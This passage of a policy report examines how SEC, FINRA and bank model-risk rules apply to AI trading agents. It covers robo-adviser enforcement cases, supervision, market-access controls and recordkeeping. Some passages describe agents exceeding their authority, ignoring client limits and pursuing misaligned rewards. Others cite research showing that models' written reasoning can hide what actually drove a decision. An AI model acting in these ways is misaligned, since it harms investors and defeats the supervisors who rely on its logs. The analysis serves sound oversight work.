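yearly cost = account value × share in cash × (return on other assets − return on cash)

If other assets earn 7% a year and cash earns 1% (assumed returns, not Schwab's), holding 6% of a $10,000 account in cash would cost the customer $36 a year, and holding 29.4% would cost about $176. The average cash holding of 12.5% would cost $75, compared with $25 for a robo-adviser that charged a common fee of 0.25%.

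The top figure is probably too high. Clients with 29.4% in cash had chosen the most conservative portfolio, which would otherwise hold a lot of bonds, and bonds rarely earn 7%. If the other assets earned 3%, the cost would be about $59. Cash also reduces losses in a bad year. If everything else fell 10%, the same client would lose about $323 less than someone with no cash. Still, the average portfolio's cash would cost as much as a 0.25% fee whenever other assets beat cash by two percentage points, which is not unusual over the long run.

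Schwab agreed in June 2022 to pay $187 million, all of it for clients, made up of about $46 million in profits, over $5 million in interest and a $135 million penalty. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) described the penalty as the largest tied to a robo-adviser. The SEC found that two Schwab subsidiaries had breached section 206(2), and that all three in the case had breached the compliance rule and section 206(4), which bans deceptive practices. It found that the brokerage subsidiary had also broken the advertising rule. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings, as is usual in SEC settlements.

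Ally Invest, which had about 80,000 advisory clients, did something similar on a smaller scale. From September 2019, its "Cash-Enhanced" accounts charged no advisory fee and held 30% in cash, regardless of the client's risk tolerance. An outside clearing broker placed the cash with banks, including Ally's own, and passed part of the interest to Ally's brokerage arm. Ally presented the cash as a buffer against risk. It told clients that it based its portfolio management on Modern Portfolio Theory, a method for getting the highest expected return at a given level of risk, but it applied the theory only to the 70% not held in cash.

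The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), dated 23 March, relies only on section 206(2). The Commission found that Ally had chosen a 30% cash allocation partly to replace the fee it wasn't charging, and did not properly disclose this until August 2025. On the same assumed returns as before, holding that much cash would cost a $10,000 account $180 a year. Ally paid $500,000, less than 1% of what Schwab paid, and the SEC did not order it to give up any profits. Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* points out that the order contains no finding that investors lost money, and that the SEC has now used this theory under two administrations.

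### Invented AI

In March 2024 the SEC settled with two advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI, a practice that lawyers call AI washing. Delphia had claimed from 2019 that it fed its clients' data, such as their social media and spending records, into a model that predicted which companies would do well. It admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had never done so, but went on making similar claims. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which it could not back up, and falsely claimed to offer tax-loss harvesting.

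Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, each for breaching rules that included the antifraud provisions and the SEC's rule on advisers' marketing. To bring either case, the SEC only had to ask the firm for evidence of what it had advertised, which didn't require an understanding of machine learning.

### Errors and tampering inside a model

Two further cases show more about how the SEC treats a faulty model, although they involved quantitative fund managers rather than robo-advisers. AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a model that estimated the risks of shares and then chose a portfolio. In 2007 its programmers introduced an error in the link between those two steps. Some figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the program did not convert them, so it gave some risks too little weight.

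An employee found the error in June 2009. A senior figure told colleagues to keep it quiet and not to fix it straight away, and the firm blamed poor returns on causes such as volatile markets. Clients did not learn of the error until April 2010. In February 2011 the firm agreed to pay clients $217 million for their losses and to pay a $25 million penalty for breaching the antifraud provisions of the Advisers Act. The SEC's case was mostly about the concealment. A firm that found the same error, fixed it that week and told its clients would have been in a much better position.

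Staff at Two Sigma knew by March 2019 that employees could change the settings of live trading models without approval, but the firm did not properly fix this until August 2023. In the meantime, one researcher made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made. In January 2025 the firm agreed to pay a $90 million penalty. It had already repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that were harmed. The SEC found that the firm had breached antifraud and compliance provisions and failed to supervise the researcher. It also found an unrelated breach of whistleblower rules.

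### Why the cases are rarely about advice

Sorted by what went wrong, the nine cases look like this:

| Firm | Year | What failed | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | 2018 | Disclosure | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable | 2018 | Disclosure | $80,000 |
| Schwab | 2022 | Disclosure | $135 million |
| Delphia | 2024 | Disclosure | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | 2024 | Disclosure | $175,000 |
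| Ally Invest | 2026 | Disclosure | $500,000 |
| AXA Rosenberg | 2011 | Code, then disclosure | $25 million |
| Betterment | 2023 | Code and disclosure | $9 million |
| Two Sigma | 2025 | Access controls | $90 million |

The SEC did not argue in any of these cases that a sensible adviser would have recommended a different portfolio. Bergen and colleagues stress that even in the Schwab case, the SEC did not allege that the cash allocations were wrongful in themselves.

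Good advice may be part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be all of it. Most robo-advisers put clients into cheap, diversified funds, which rarely serve clients very badly, and Schwab maintained in *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* that it had designed its portfolios to give clients competitive returns. But the 2021 examinations found that many firms had never tested whether their advice was sound. In the Schwab case, the SEC had the company's own analysis showing that clients would usually be worse off, yet charged it only over what it had said.

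The other explanation, that disclosure violations are easier to prove than bad advice, fits better. To show that Wealthfront's statement was false, the SEC had to compare one sentence with what the software did. To show that 30% in cash was bad advice for an Ally client, it would have needed that client's circumstances, a better portfolio for comparison and an answer to the objection that cash would have helped in a crash. It would then have had to repeat this for thousands of other clients. Since section 206(2) does not require proof of intent or client losses, the SEC had little reason to do the extra work.

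The AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma cases support this explanation. In these two cases the SEC came closest to saying that clients got the wrong investments. In both, it could compare the trades with what the firm's own model would have done without the error or the tampering, so it did not need a theory of what makes a good portfolio.

The SEC also focuses on disclosure because the law often lets an adviser keep a conflict of interest if clients give informed consent. Before launching its robo-adviser, Schwab had a brochure that disclosed the conflict and warned that clients would hold more cash as a result, which could hurt returns in a rising market. Schwab removed those details after critical press coverage. If it had kept them, the SEC might have had no case, even though clients would have held the same amount of cash.

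Political preference may matter too. According to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges With Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*, the current SEC has based all but one of its actions for breach of fiduciary duty on undisclosed conflicts rather than on the duty of care. The current SEC's approach can't explain the earlier cases, which span several administrations, but it makes a case about the quality of an agent's advice less likely in the near future.

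Clients have had little success in getting courts to judge the advice itself. Three Schwab clients brought a class action over the cash allocations, arguing that they had cost investors as much as $500 million in market gains. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2022 (InvestmentNews, *Judge tosses class-action complaint against Schwab robo-adviser*, 2022), and the Ninth Circuit (2023) agreed that the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 precluded it. The statute blocks most large class actions under state law that allege deception in connection with trades in listed securities, so no court decided whether the cash allocations were bad for Schwab's clients. Clients can't sue for damages under section 206 of the Advisers Act either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the Act lets them do little more than cancel the contract and recover their fees.

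### What would carry over to agents

The SEC's theory in the Wealthfront case is the easiest to apply to AI agents. If an adviser tells clients that its agent never buys on borrowed money, and the logs show that it did, the SEC can bring a case without explaining why the model did it. Such promises are riskier to make about agents than about earlier robo-advisers. Wealthfront could have made its statement true by adding a fixed rule to its software, but a language model that is merely instructed to avoid wash sales may follow the instruction only 99 times out of 100. The firm could then truthfully say "we instruct our agent to avoid wash sales" but not "our agent avoids any wash sale." To make the second claim, it would need a separate program that blocks wash sales.

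The legal theory in the Delphia case applies unchanged to AI agents, since a firm can exaggerate what its agent does just as easily as it can claim to use an algorithm that doesn't exist.

The Schwab and Ally cases are good precedents when people at a firm made the choice that earned it money, for instance by limiting the agent to in-house funds or by setting it to trade more often because the brokerage earns money on each order. They are less useful when the agent's preference comes from training. In both cases the SEC could point to the firm's reasons for choosing a number, but with a trained preference there may be no such reasons to find.

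A failure like Two Sigma's could happen through the instructions that a firm gives its agent. An employee could change trades in thousands of accounts by adding one sentence, and the edit might look like a harmless improvement in wording. Firms should presumably control those instructions, and the agent's permission to use particular tools, as strictly as they control code. Updates from the model's supplier are harder to control. In 2021 many advisers that used another company's platform told examiners that the provider notified them of changes. A firm renting a model could demand the same notice in its contract, but it wouldn't know from the notice alone how the trades would change.

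The SEC's theory in AXA Rosenberg applies only partly to AI agents. In that case, the programmers at least had a correct version of the program in mind, and the SEC could measure the loss against it. When an agent reads the news and picks a poor share, the code may be working properly, and nobody can say what the agent was supposed to pick. The theory still applies to concealment. If a firm's own tests show that its agent regularly ignores clients' limits, and the firm keeps selling it without telling them, the SEC would have a strong case.

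All nine cases were against investment advisers or their affiliates. A broker that successfully argues it isn't an adviser would not be subject to section 206, though other antifraud rules and FINRA's advertising rules would still apply to what it says about its agents. The cases offer little guidance on an agent that a customer connects to a brokerage account. The SEC could act against a broker that misdescribed the connection, for example by claiming that the agent can't see the customer's other accounts when it can. But if the agent trades badly, the customer would have to show that someone owed them good advice, and the SEC has never had to prove what counts as good advice, even from a robo-adviser.

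## How brokers must supervise, limit and record what an agent does

FINRA can discipline a broker for poor supervision without proving that any advice was bad. It only has to show that the firm lacked a reasonable system for preventing violations. The duty to supervise also covers self-directed accounts, where the broker denies giving advice, so it applies to far more of what agents do than the duties on advice do.

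### What Rule 3110 requires

Under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, each member firm must run a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The standard is reasonableness, so a firm doesn't break this rule every time an employee breaks another one. The main steps are:

1. **Written procedures.** The firm writes down how it supervises each type of business and the people who carry it out, and amends the procedures when the law or its own system changes.
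2. **A designated supervisor.** The firm puts a registered principal, a manager who has qualified with FINRA to supervise, in charge of each type of business. Every registered employee must also have a supervisor.
3. **Review of activity.** A principal reviews all the firm's securities transactions and leaves written evidence of having done so. The firm must also review correspondence and respond to written complaints.
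4. **Testing.** At least once a year the firm reviews its businesses, which includes examining customers' accounts periodically for "irregularities or abuses". A companion rule, 3120, adds a yearly test of the procedures themselves.

FINRA lets firms use a risk-based system to meet the requirement to review "all" transactions. The firm picks out the trades most likely to involve a violation and need not study the rest in detail.

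### Supervising something that is not a person

Much of Rule 3110 is designed for supervising people. Before registering a new broker, a firm must investigate the applicant's character, reputation, qualifications and experience. It must hold a compliance meeting with each registered person at least once a year. A supervisor who sees an odd trade can ask the broker about it, send them for training, cut their pay or dismiss them. Brokers also have a reason to follow the rules, because they could lose their licence and income.

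An AI agent will answer questions about a trade, but it may invent the answer. The firm can rewrite the agent's instructions or remove some of its tools, but a correction meant for one kind of trade may also change how it handles others, in thousands of accounts at once.

Agents don't fit the usual methods for supervising systems either. A firm can test an order router against its specification and retest it after each change, but nobody can write an equally complete specification for picking promising companies out of the news. Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, wrote in the FINRA post *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may lack the "transparency and predictability" that traditional supervision relies on, and that they lack tacit knowledge. An experienced broker, for example, knows without a written rule that an elderly client who suddenly wants to sell everything may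 be talking to a fraudster.

A firm-run agent falls within Rule 3110 because the rule covers a firm's types of business as well as its people, and running trading agents for customers is a type of business. Deciding who should supervise the agent is harder. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) describes one approach at the bank BNY, where each of 134 "digital employees" has its own login and a human manager responsible for its training and quality control.

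Naming a manager makes someone answerable for the agent, but supervising an agent is a much bigger job than supervising a broker. If one trading agent serves 150,000 accounts, its manager is responsible for what it does in all of them. The rule also requires firms to make reasonable efforts to check that supervisors are qualified, and a principal who understands share trading may know little about language models. A firm would probably need a principal and an engineer to supervise the agent together.

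Some firms will want to have a second model review the first one's trades. Rule 3110 generally bars supervisors from supervising their own activities, but that ban applies to people, so it wouldn't stop a firm from using one copy of a model to review another. But the two copies would probably miss many of the same errors, so the firm would have trouble arguing that the arrangement was reasonably designed.

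An agent that a customer connects to a brokerage account doesn't belong to the broker, but its orders are part of the broker's business. Robinhood says it doesn't supervise outside agents, which may be true, but it must still supervise their trades. The broker needs a system for spotting manipulation or a hijacked account, whoever or whatever placed the order. One part of Rule 3110 requires firms to look for insider trading and manipulation and promptly investigate suspicious trades, but oddly it lists only the accounts of the firm, its staff and certain relatives, not those of ordinary customers. A Robinhood employee testing an agent would come under that provision, while a customer running the same agent would come only under the general review.

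### Knight Capital and the market access rule

When software goes wrong quickly, a review after the trade is too late. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, partly because some brokers were letting fast-trading customers send orders to exchanges in the broker's name without any checks. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches buyers and sellers) to apply automatic controls to every order before it reaches the market.

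The controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to duplicate earlier ones. They must block orders for securities the customer isn't allowed to trade, and keep out anyone the broker hasn't authorised. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

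The best example of why such controls matter came less than two years later, at Knight Capital, one of the largest American trading firms. In the days before 1 August 2012, Knight installed new code on its order router, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, incoming orders on that server triggered an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled.

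While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. It ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without holding them. It lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue from outside investors within days.

Knight's staff had chances to prevent or contain the loss. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

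The SEC brought its first case under the market access rule against Knight, which paid $12 million in October 2013. Knight had checked orders entering the router but not orders leaving it. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount.

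The Knight case shows that a person watching a screen is a poor defence against a fast failure, since five minutes spent working out what was happening would have cost Knight about $50 million. Knight's software was ordinary code, so the case isn't evidence of how often AI agents will fail.

### Limits that a customer cannot switch off

A broker's duties under the market access rule don't change even if a customer turns off trade approvals for an agent, raises its budget and accepts every disclaimer. The rule requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the broker can't hand its credit limits over to the customer or to OpenAI. It can assign certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer, but an AI company ordinarily isn't one. The rule applies in the same way whether a person typed the order or Claude sent it.

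The rule protects brokers and markets from runaway orders but does little to protect customers from bad choices. Suppose an agent has an account holding $1,700. If it confuses dollars with shares and orders 1,700 shares at $50 each, the credit limit should stop the $85,000 order. If it gets stuck and sends the same order every second, the check for duplicates should catch that. But if it puts all $1,700 into a failing company because of a rumour, the order passes every check.

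Limits on borrowing also apply regardless of what the customer has agreed to. FINRA's Rule 4210 sets minimum equity levels for accounts that trade with borrowed money. In June 2026, FINRA began replacing the rule's day-trading provisions with intraday standards, which it is phasing in until October 2027. An agent that opens and closes positions within the day could run into these standards far more often than a person who trades once a month.

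The market access rule has a gap for retail orders. It applies to the broker whose access puts an order on an exchange or alternative trading system, but retail brokers send many orders to trading firms that fill them from their own holdings, so those orders may never reach either. If a trading firm does pass one on, the rule applies to that firm's controls. A retail broker would struggle to defend relying entirely on other firms' checks under Rule 3110, but that rule imposes a vaguer duty than a required limit on each order. Limits on each customer also won't reveal that thousands of agents are buying the same stock.

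### What the broker has to record

Two SEC rules set out what brokers must write down and keep. Rule 17a-3 requires a record of every order, including its terms, its timing, who entered it and whether a customer entered it electronically. A broker that treats a connected agent's order as the customer's own could therefore record only that the customer placed it online. The order record doesn't have to show that software chose the share. Adding a field for this would cost little and would let examiners find agents' trades.

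Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications relating to their "business as such", generally for at least three years. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether these communications include what people type into an AI system and what it returns. In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan set out the arguments using the example of a compliance officer who drafts a firm's procedures with ChatGPT and keeps no record of the conversation.

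The conversation is arguably not a record, because communication takes place between people, while a prompt is a command to a machine, like a search query or a spreadsheet formula. Drafting compliance procedures may not be "business as such" either. But prompts go to a company whose employees may read them, and FINRA already treats a chatbot's messages to customers as the firm's own communications. Diamond and Sheridan also argue from the purpose of the rules that if firms could discard prompts, staff could hide how they reached a decision. In February 2026, in a case about text messages, a federal court in Illinois rejected one firm's argument that "business as such" was too vague to enforce.

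The argument for keeping prompts is stronger for a trading agent than for a drafting tool, because Rule 17a-3 covers orders and "any other instruction" to buy or sell securities. A chat message telling a broker's agent to buy $100 of a share after each 2% fall is an instruction in the ordinary sense.

The securities industry group SIFMA's *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025) asks the SEC to narrow the range of electronic messages that firms must retain, to reduce unnecessary costs. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the proposal would expressly exclude inputs to AI tools and their outputs. The exclusion is reasonable for automatic meeting summaries, but for trading agents it could remove the best record of what the customer asked for. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC's agenda for October included two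 record-keeping proposals, one to clarify or remove the "business as such" test.

To reconstruct a disputed trade, an investigator would want at least the following:

| Record | What it would show | Who has it for a firm-run agent | Who has it for a customer-connected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including standing instructions | What the customer and the firm asked for | The broker | The AI company, and perhaps the customer |
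| Tool calls and their results | What the agent looked up and ordered, and when | The broker | The broker has only the calls to its own tools |
| Stated reasoning | The explanation the model wrote | The broker, perhaps only as a summary | The AI company |
| Model version | Whether an update came before the trade | The broker, if the supplier discloses it | The AI company |

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. For a firm-run agent, the firm mostly just has to decide to do this. But the most useful records of a customer-connected agent are held by an AI company that isn't a broker and has no duty under Rule 17a-4 to keep them, and the customer may be able to delete them.

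The logs also create a risk because they contain details of customers' finances. Saurack explains that the SEC's amended Regulation S-P requires a broker to notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their data, even if the breach happened at a supplier.

### Whether stated reasoning explains a trade

The reasoning that many models write out before they act may omit what actually led to the decision, so a log of it may not show an examiner why an agent bought a share. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. Both models are now old and the test did not involve trading, but an agent could similarly buy a share because of a promotional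 article and cite only the company's earnings in its reasoning.

Human brokers also give tidy explanations after the fact, and regulators check them against the records. An examiner can do the same with an agent. If the agent wrote that it bought a share because of strong quarterly results, its tool calls will show whether it opened those results. The firm can also rerun the decision many times with the results removed. If the agent buys the share just as often, the results probably weren't the reason.

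An agent's stated reasoning is more useful as evidence against the firm than in its favour. If the agent writes "this exceeds the client's limit, but the return is attractive", that is good evidence that the model had access to the limit when it chose the trade. An explanation of why a trade suits the client is much weaker evidence, since a model can produce one for nearly any trade. Firms should keep the reasoning as possible evidence of breaches but not rely on it to show that their agents behave well.

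### FINRA's guidance on AI since 2024

FINRA has no rule written specifically for AI. Its *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (June 2024) created no new requirements, but stated that FINRA's rules are "technology neutral" and apply to AI as they do to any other tool. They apply whether a firm builds the tool or gets it from another company, including AI features in products the firm already uses. If a firm uses AI to help supervise its staff, its procedures should cover the model's reliability and accuracy.

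FINRA's oversight report for 2026, dated 9 December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, mishandle sensitive data or lack specialist knowledge. It added that long chains of reasoning could make results hard to trace.

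FINRA also listed "misaligned or poorly designed reward functions", which could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors, firms or markets. For example, an agent rewarded for filling orders quickly might learn to accept worse prices. A supervisor who checked only whether orders were filled would miss the problem. A broker that rents its model would have to look for signs of such problems in the agent's trades.

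In its 2024 notice, FINRA said that procedures for using AI in supervision should address a model's reliability, but its later report said only that they "may consider" it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) still took the report to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, adapted quality-control testing, or both.

Ruppert's observations followed on 27 January 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). After talking to numerous firms, FINRA staff sorted the agents those firms were exploring into six types. One type, the trade execution agent, analyses markets, generates strategies and carries out transactions with varying amounts of human oversight. FINRA described this type two months before Public began rolling out its own. Ruppert asked firms for feedback and, again, set no new requirements.

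In July FINRA proposed a rule change that covers firms' written communications rather than agents' trading. Currently, a principal must approve most retail communications, which are written messages that go to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, before the firm uses them. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) would let each firm decide which categories need advance approval, based on factors such as the product's complexity, whether the message makes a recommendation and whether it seems tailored to an individual. Firms that skipped advance approval for some messages would have to train staff, monitor what went out and keep evidence of both, and they would remain fully responsible for the content.

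FINRA's reasons for the proposal included the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. In *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Collins supported the idea but asked how a firm should document risk-based supervision in practice. Gupta, a specialist in model risk, argued in a separate comment with the same title that the debate should be about whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system, not about the choice between advance approval and risk-based review.

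FINRA held a roundtable on AI in September and was still gathering views as of 12 October. FINRA's agenda of that date lists draft guidance on "use of AI tools in the application of FINRA Rules", due in the last quarter of 2026 or later. That wording could cover trading agents, or it could refer mainly to firms' compliance software.

FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warned that agents can go beyond their intended scope and compound their own errors. Its suggested practices include keeping detailed activity logs, establishing clear authority to shut an agent down, narrowly limiting agents' access to the firm's systems, and blocking all access to systems for trading,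 payments or changing accounts.

A trading agent can't work without the access that FINRA suggested withholding. FINRA may have been thinking of agents that do a firm's office work, and its oversight reports aren't binding. Even so, a broker whose agent trades for customers would now have to explain to an examiner why the agent needs that access.

### Whether a person should approve each action

Firms complain that checking everything an AI system does removes the reason for having it. FINRA reports that commenters called a principal's advance approval of communications "incongruous" with extensive use of AI to review them. The argument is stronger for trades, because prices move while an order waits for approval. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that it is unrealistic for a person to review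 each action at the speed of agentic trading. The Bank is considering kill switches, among other measures.

The complaint overstates what FINRA requires for trades. Rule 3110 allows firms to use risk-based review after trades are made. Rule 3260 comes closest to requiring approval of every trade. It requires a firm to promptly approve in writing each order that it or its brokers place using discretion over a customer's account. This approval comes after the order is placed, and the rule would apply to an in-app agent only if the firm, not the customer, held the discretion.

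If it did apply, the cost would be high. If the agent in each of 150,000 accounts placed two orders a day and supervisors spent one minute checking each order, the firm would need 625 supervisors working eight-hour days. At $30 an hour, the checks would cost $250 a year per account, or about 15% of the $1,700 in the average Robinhood agent account.

FINRA still has good reasons for wanting people involved. An agent can exceed its authority or act on an invented fact while every order stays within the automatic limits. A person who isn't approving orders out of habit might notice that the agent has bought the wrong company because two names are similar. FINRA asks firms to consider "where" to put human checks, so firms could save them for unusual cases, such as an agent's first options trade, an order that would use most of an account, or the first day after a model update.

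Brokers also have to plan for shutting an agent down. If a broker stops one halfway through a rebalance, the customer may have sold the old investments and not yet bought the new ones. Someone at the firm has to have the authority to stop the agent, and someone has to deal with the positions it leaves behind.

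## Model risk management rules for banks, from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

FINRA expects brokers to use reliable AI tools but has said little about how to test them. Bank regulators have written much more. In 2011 they described how a bank should test, approve, monitor and limit the models it relies on, a process they call model risk management. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance and left AI agents out of the new version.

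### How SR 11-7 worked

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would move together.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A typical example is a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default. The definition also covered models that take human judgement as an input, as long as the output was a number. The guidance listed managing clients' assets among the uses of models.

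The agencies saw two main ways for a model to do harm. It could contain an error, or people could use a sound model for something it wasn't built to do, such as applying a formula for home loans to credit cards. To guard against both, a bank kept an inventory of its models, recording what each was for and where it should not be used. People who had not built a model then validated it, which meant testing whether it was sound and worked as intended. Validation had three parts:

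- Conceptual soundness: do the theory, the data and the assumptions make sense for this purpose?
- Ongoing monitoring: does the model still work as customers, products and markets change?
- Outcomes analysis: how do the model's estimates compare with what happened?

Outcomes analysis is straightforward for a default model. Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, so the bank expects 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the actual number would typically differ from 200 by about 14 through chance alone (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98). If 300 borrowers default, the difference is 100, about seven times what chance would typically produce, and the bank knows it has a problem.

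SR 11-7's guiding principle was "effective challenge", critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. The agencies thought this depended on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on a model's launch has the wrong incentives, and one whom senior managers can ignore has no influence. The agencies also thought banks couldn't rely on a model's users to complain, because users are less likely to question results that favour them.

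### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies kept validation and effective challenge but reduced what they expect of banks in four ways.

SR 26-2 narrowed the definition of a model, which now has to be a "complex" quantitative method. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. In a bank's robo-adviser, the theory-based part that picks a portfolio would probably still be a model, but a rule to rebalance whenever shares drift five percentage points from their target probably would not.

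They also tied a bank's effort more closely to materiality. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it and watch for changes. This approach is sensible for a bank's own lending but could understate harm to customers. Robinhood's agent accounts together hold about $250 million, less than 1% of the assets of a $30 billion bank. A bank that measured exposure by portfolio size might consider such a product minor even though 150,000 people used it.

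The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the 2011 text had no threshold, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) points out. Smaller banks may still need it if they use unusually many or unusually complex models, or if their business goes beyond traditional community banking. Coastal Community Bank is far below the threshold, but it issues Robinhood's card for AI agents, which is not traditional community banking.

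Finally, the agencies stated that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 was also guidance, but banks treated it almost as a requirement. Under a footnote in SR 26-2, examiners can still act when poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". An examiner who finds that a bank never validated an important model must now argue that this was unsafe, rather than just cite the missing validation.

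SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 are written for banks, though people often describe them as binding the whole financial industry, including brokers and investment advisers. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, defines "banks" as the institutions that the OCC or the Federal Reserve primarily supervises, and SR 26-2 is addressed to banking organisations. A broker in a banking group may follow the group's policy on models, and any firm can copy the method. But SEC and FINRA examiners cannot cite Robinhood Financial for departing from SR 26-2, which isn't binding even on banks.

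### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

In another footnote, the agencies describe generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". Older kinds of machine learning models, such as those that score card payments for fraud, remain in scope.

Under the next sentence of the footnote, a bank's own "risk management and governance practices" should guide its choice of controls for any tool that SR 26-2 doesn't cover. A bank that wanted to offer a trading agent would use its existing processes for approving new products, vetting suppliers, restricting access to its systems and complying with consumer law. Those processes would lead it to check OpenAI's security and limit who can edit the agent's instructions, but they would not determine how many tests the agent has to pass or who can stop the launch if it fails them.

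The exclusion may have changed less than it seems. SR 11-7 covered methods that produce quantitative estimates, and an order to buy ten shares is not clearly an estimate. In 2011, the agencies still wanted banks to apply "a rigorous control process" to qualitative methods outside the definition, but the comparable sentence in SR 26-2 leaves the choice of controls to the bank.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed on 1 May that the new guidance does not apply to generative or agentic AI. She said she expected other risk-management practices to help banks adopt these kinds of AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The agencies are also revising their guidance on one of those practices, managing the risks of outside suppliers, which would matter to any bank that rents its model. They proposed the new version in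 September and gave the public more time to comment in November (Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026)).

In the OCC bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. A request for information is a set of public questions that often comes before new guidance. The agencies had not issued the request by mid-June, according to the security company DefenseStorm (2026), and it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

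The OCC later acted on its own, giving its examiners a framework on 4 November for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", its new term for artificial intelligence, taken from a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) describes the framework as "more applicable to generative and agentic" systems because SR 26-2 already covers the others. It also discloses that it used AI to help prepare the document.

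The OCC's examiners may rank a system by the harm it could do, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 probably would not cover the simple agent because it follows fixed rules, so the same software can rank in opposite ways under the two documents. The OCC's November ranking makes more sense for retail customers, because a simple trading program can lose their money as easily as a sophisticated one.

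According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC considers parts of model risk management useful for agents, but would adapt them to models that give varying answers and that suppliers update continually. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A bank's plans for failures may also cover outside agents that reach the bank through its apps and websites, so examiners could ask about agents that customers connect.

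The framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will still study it to learn what examiners may ask. Examiners had already begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published its own examination questions and risk tiers in September.

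### Taking an agent through the old steps

If a bank ignored the exclusion and applied SR 11-7 to a trading agent, it would first have to enter the agent in its model inventory. To do that, it would have to decide what counts as the model.

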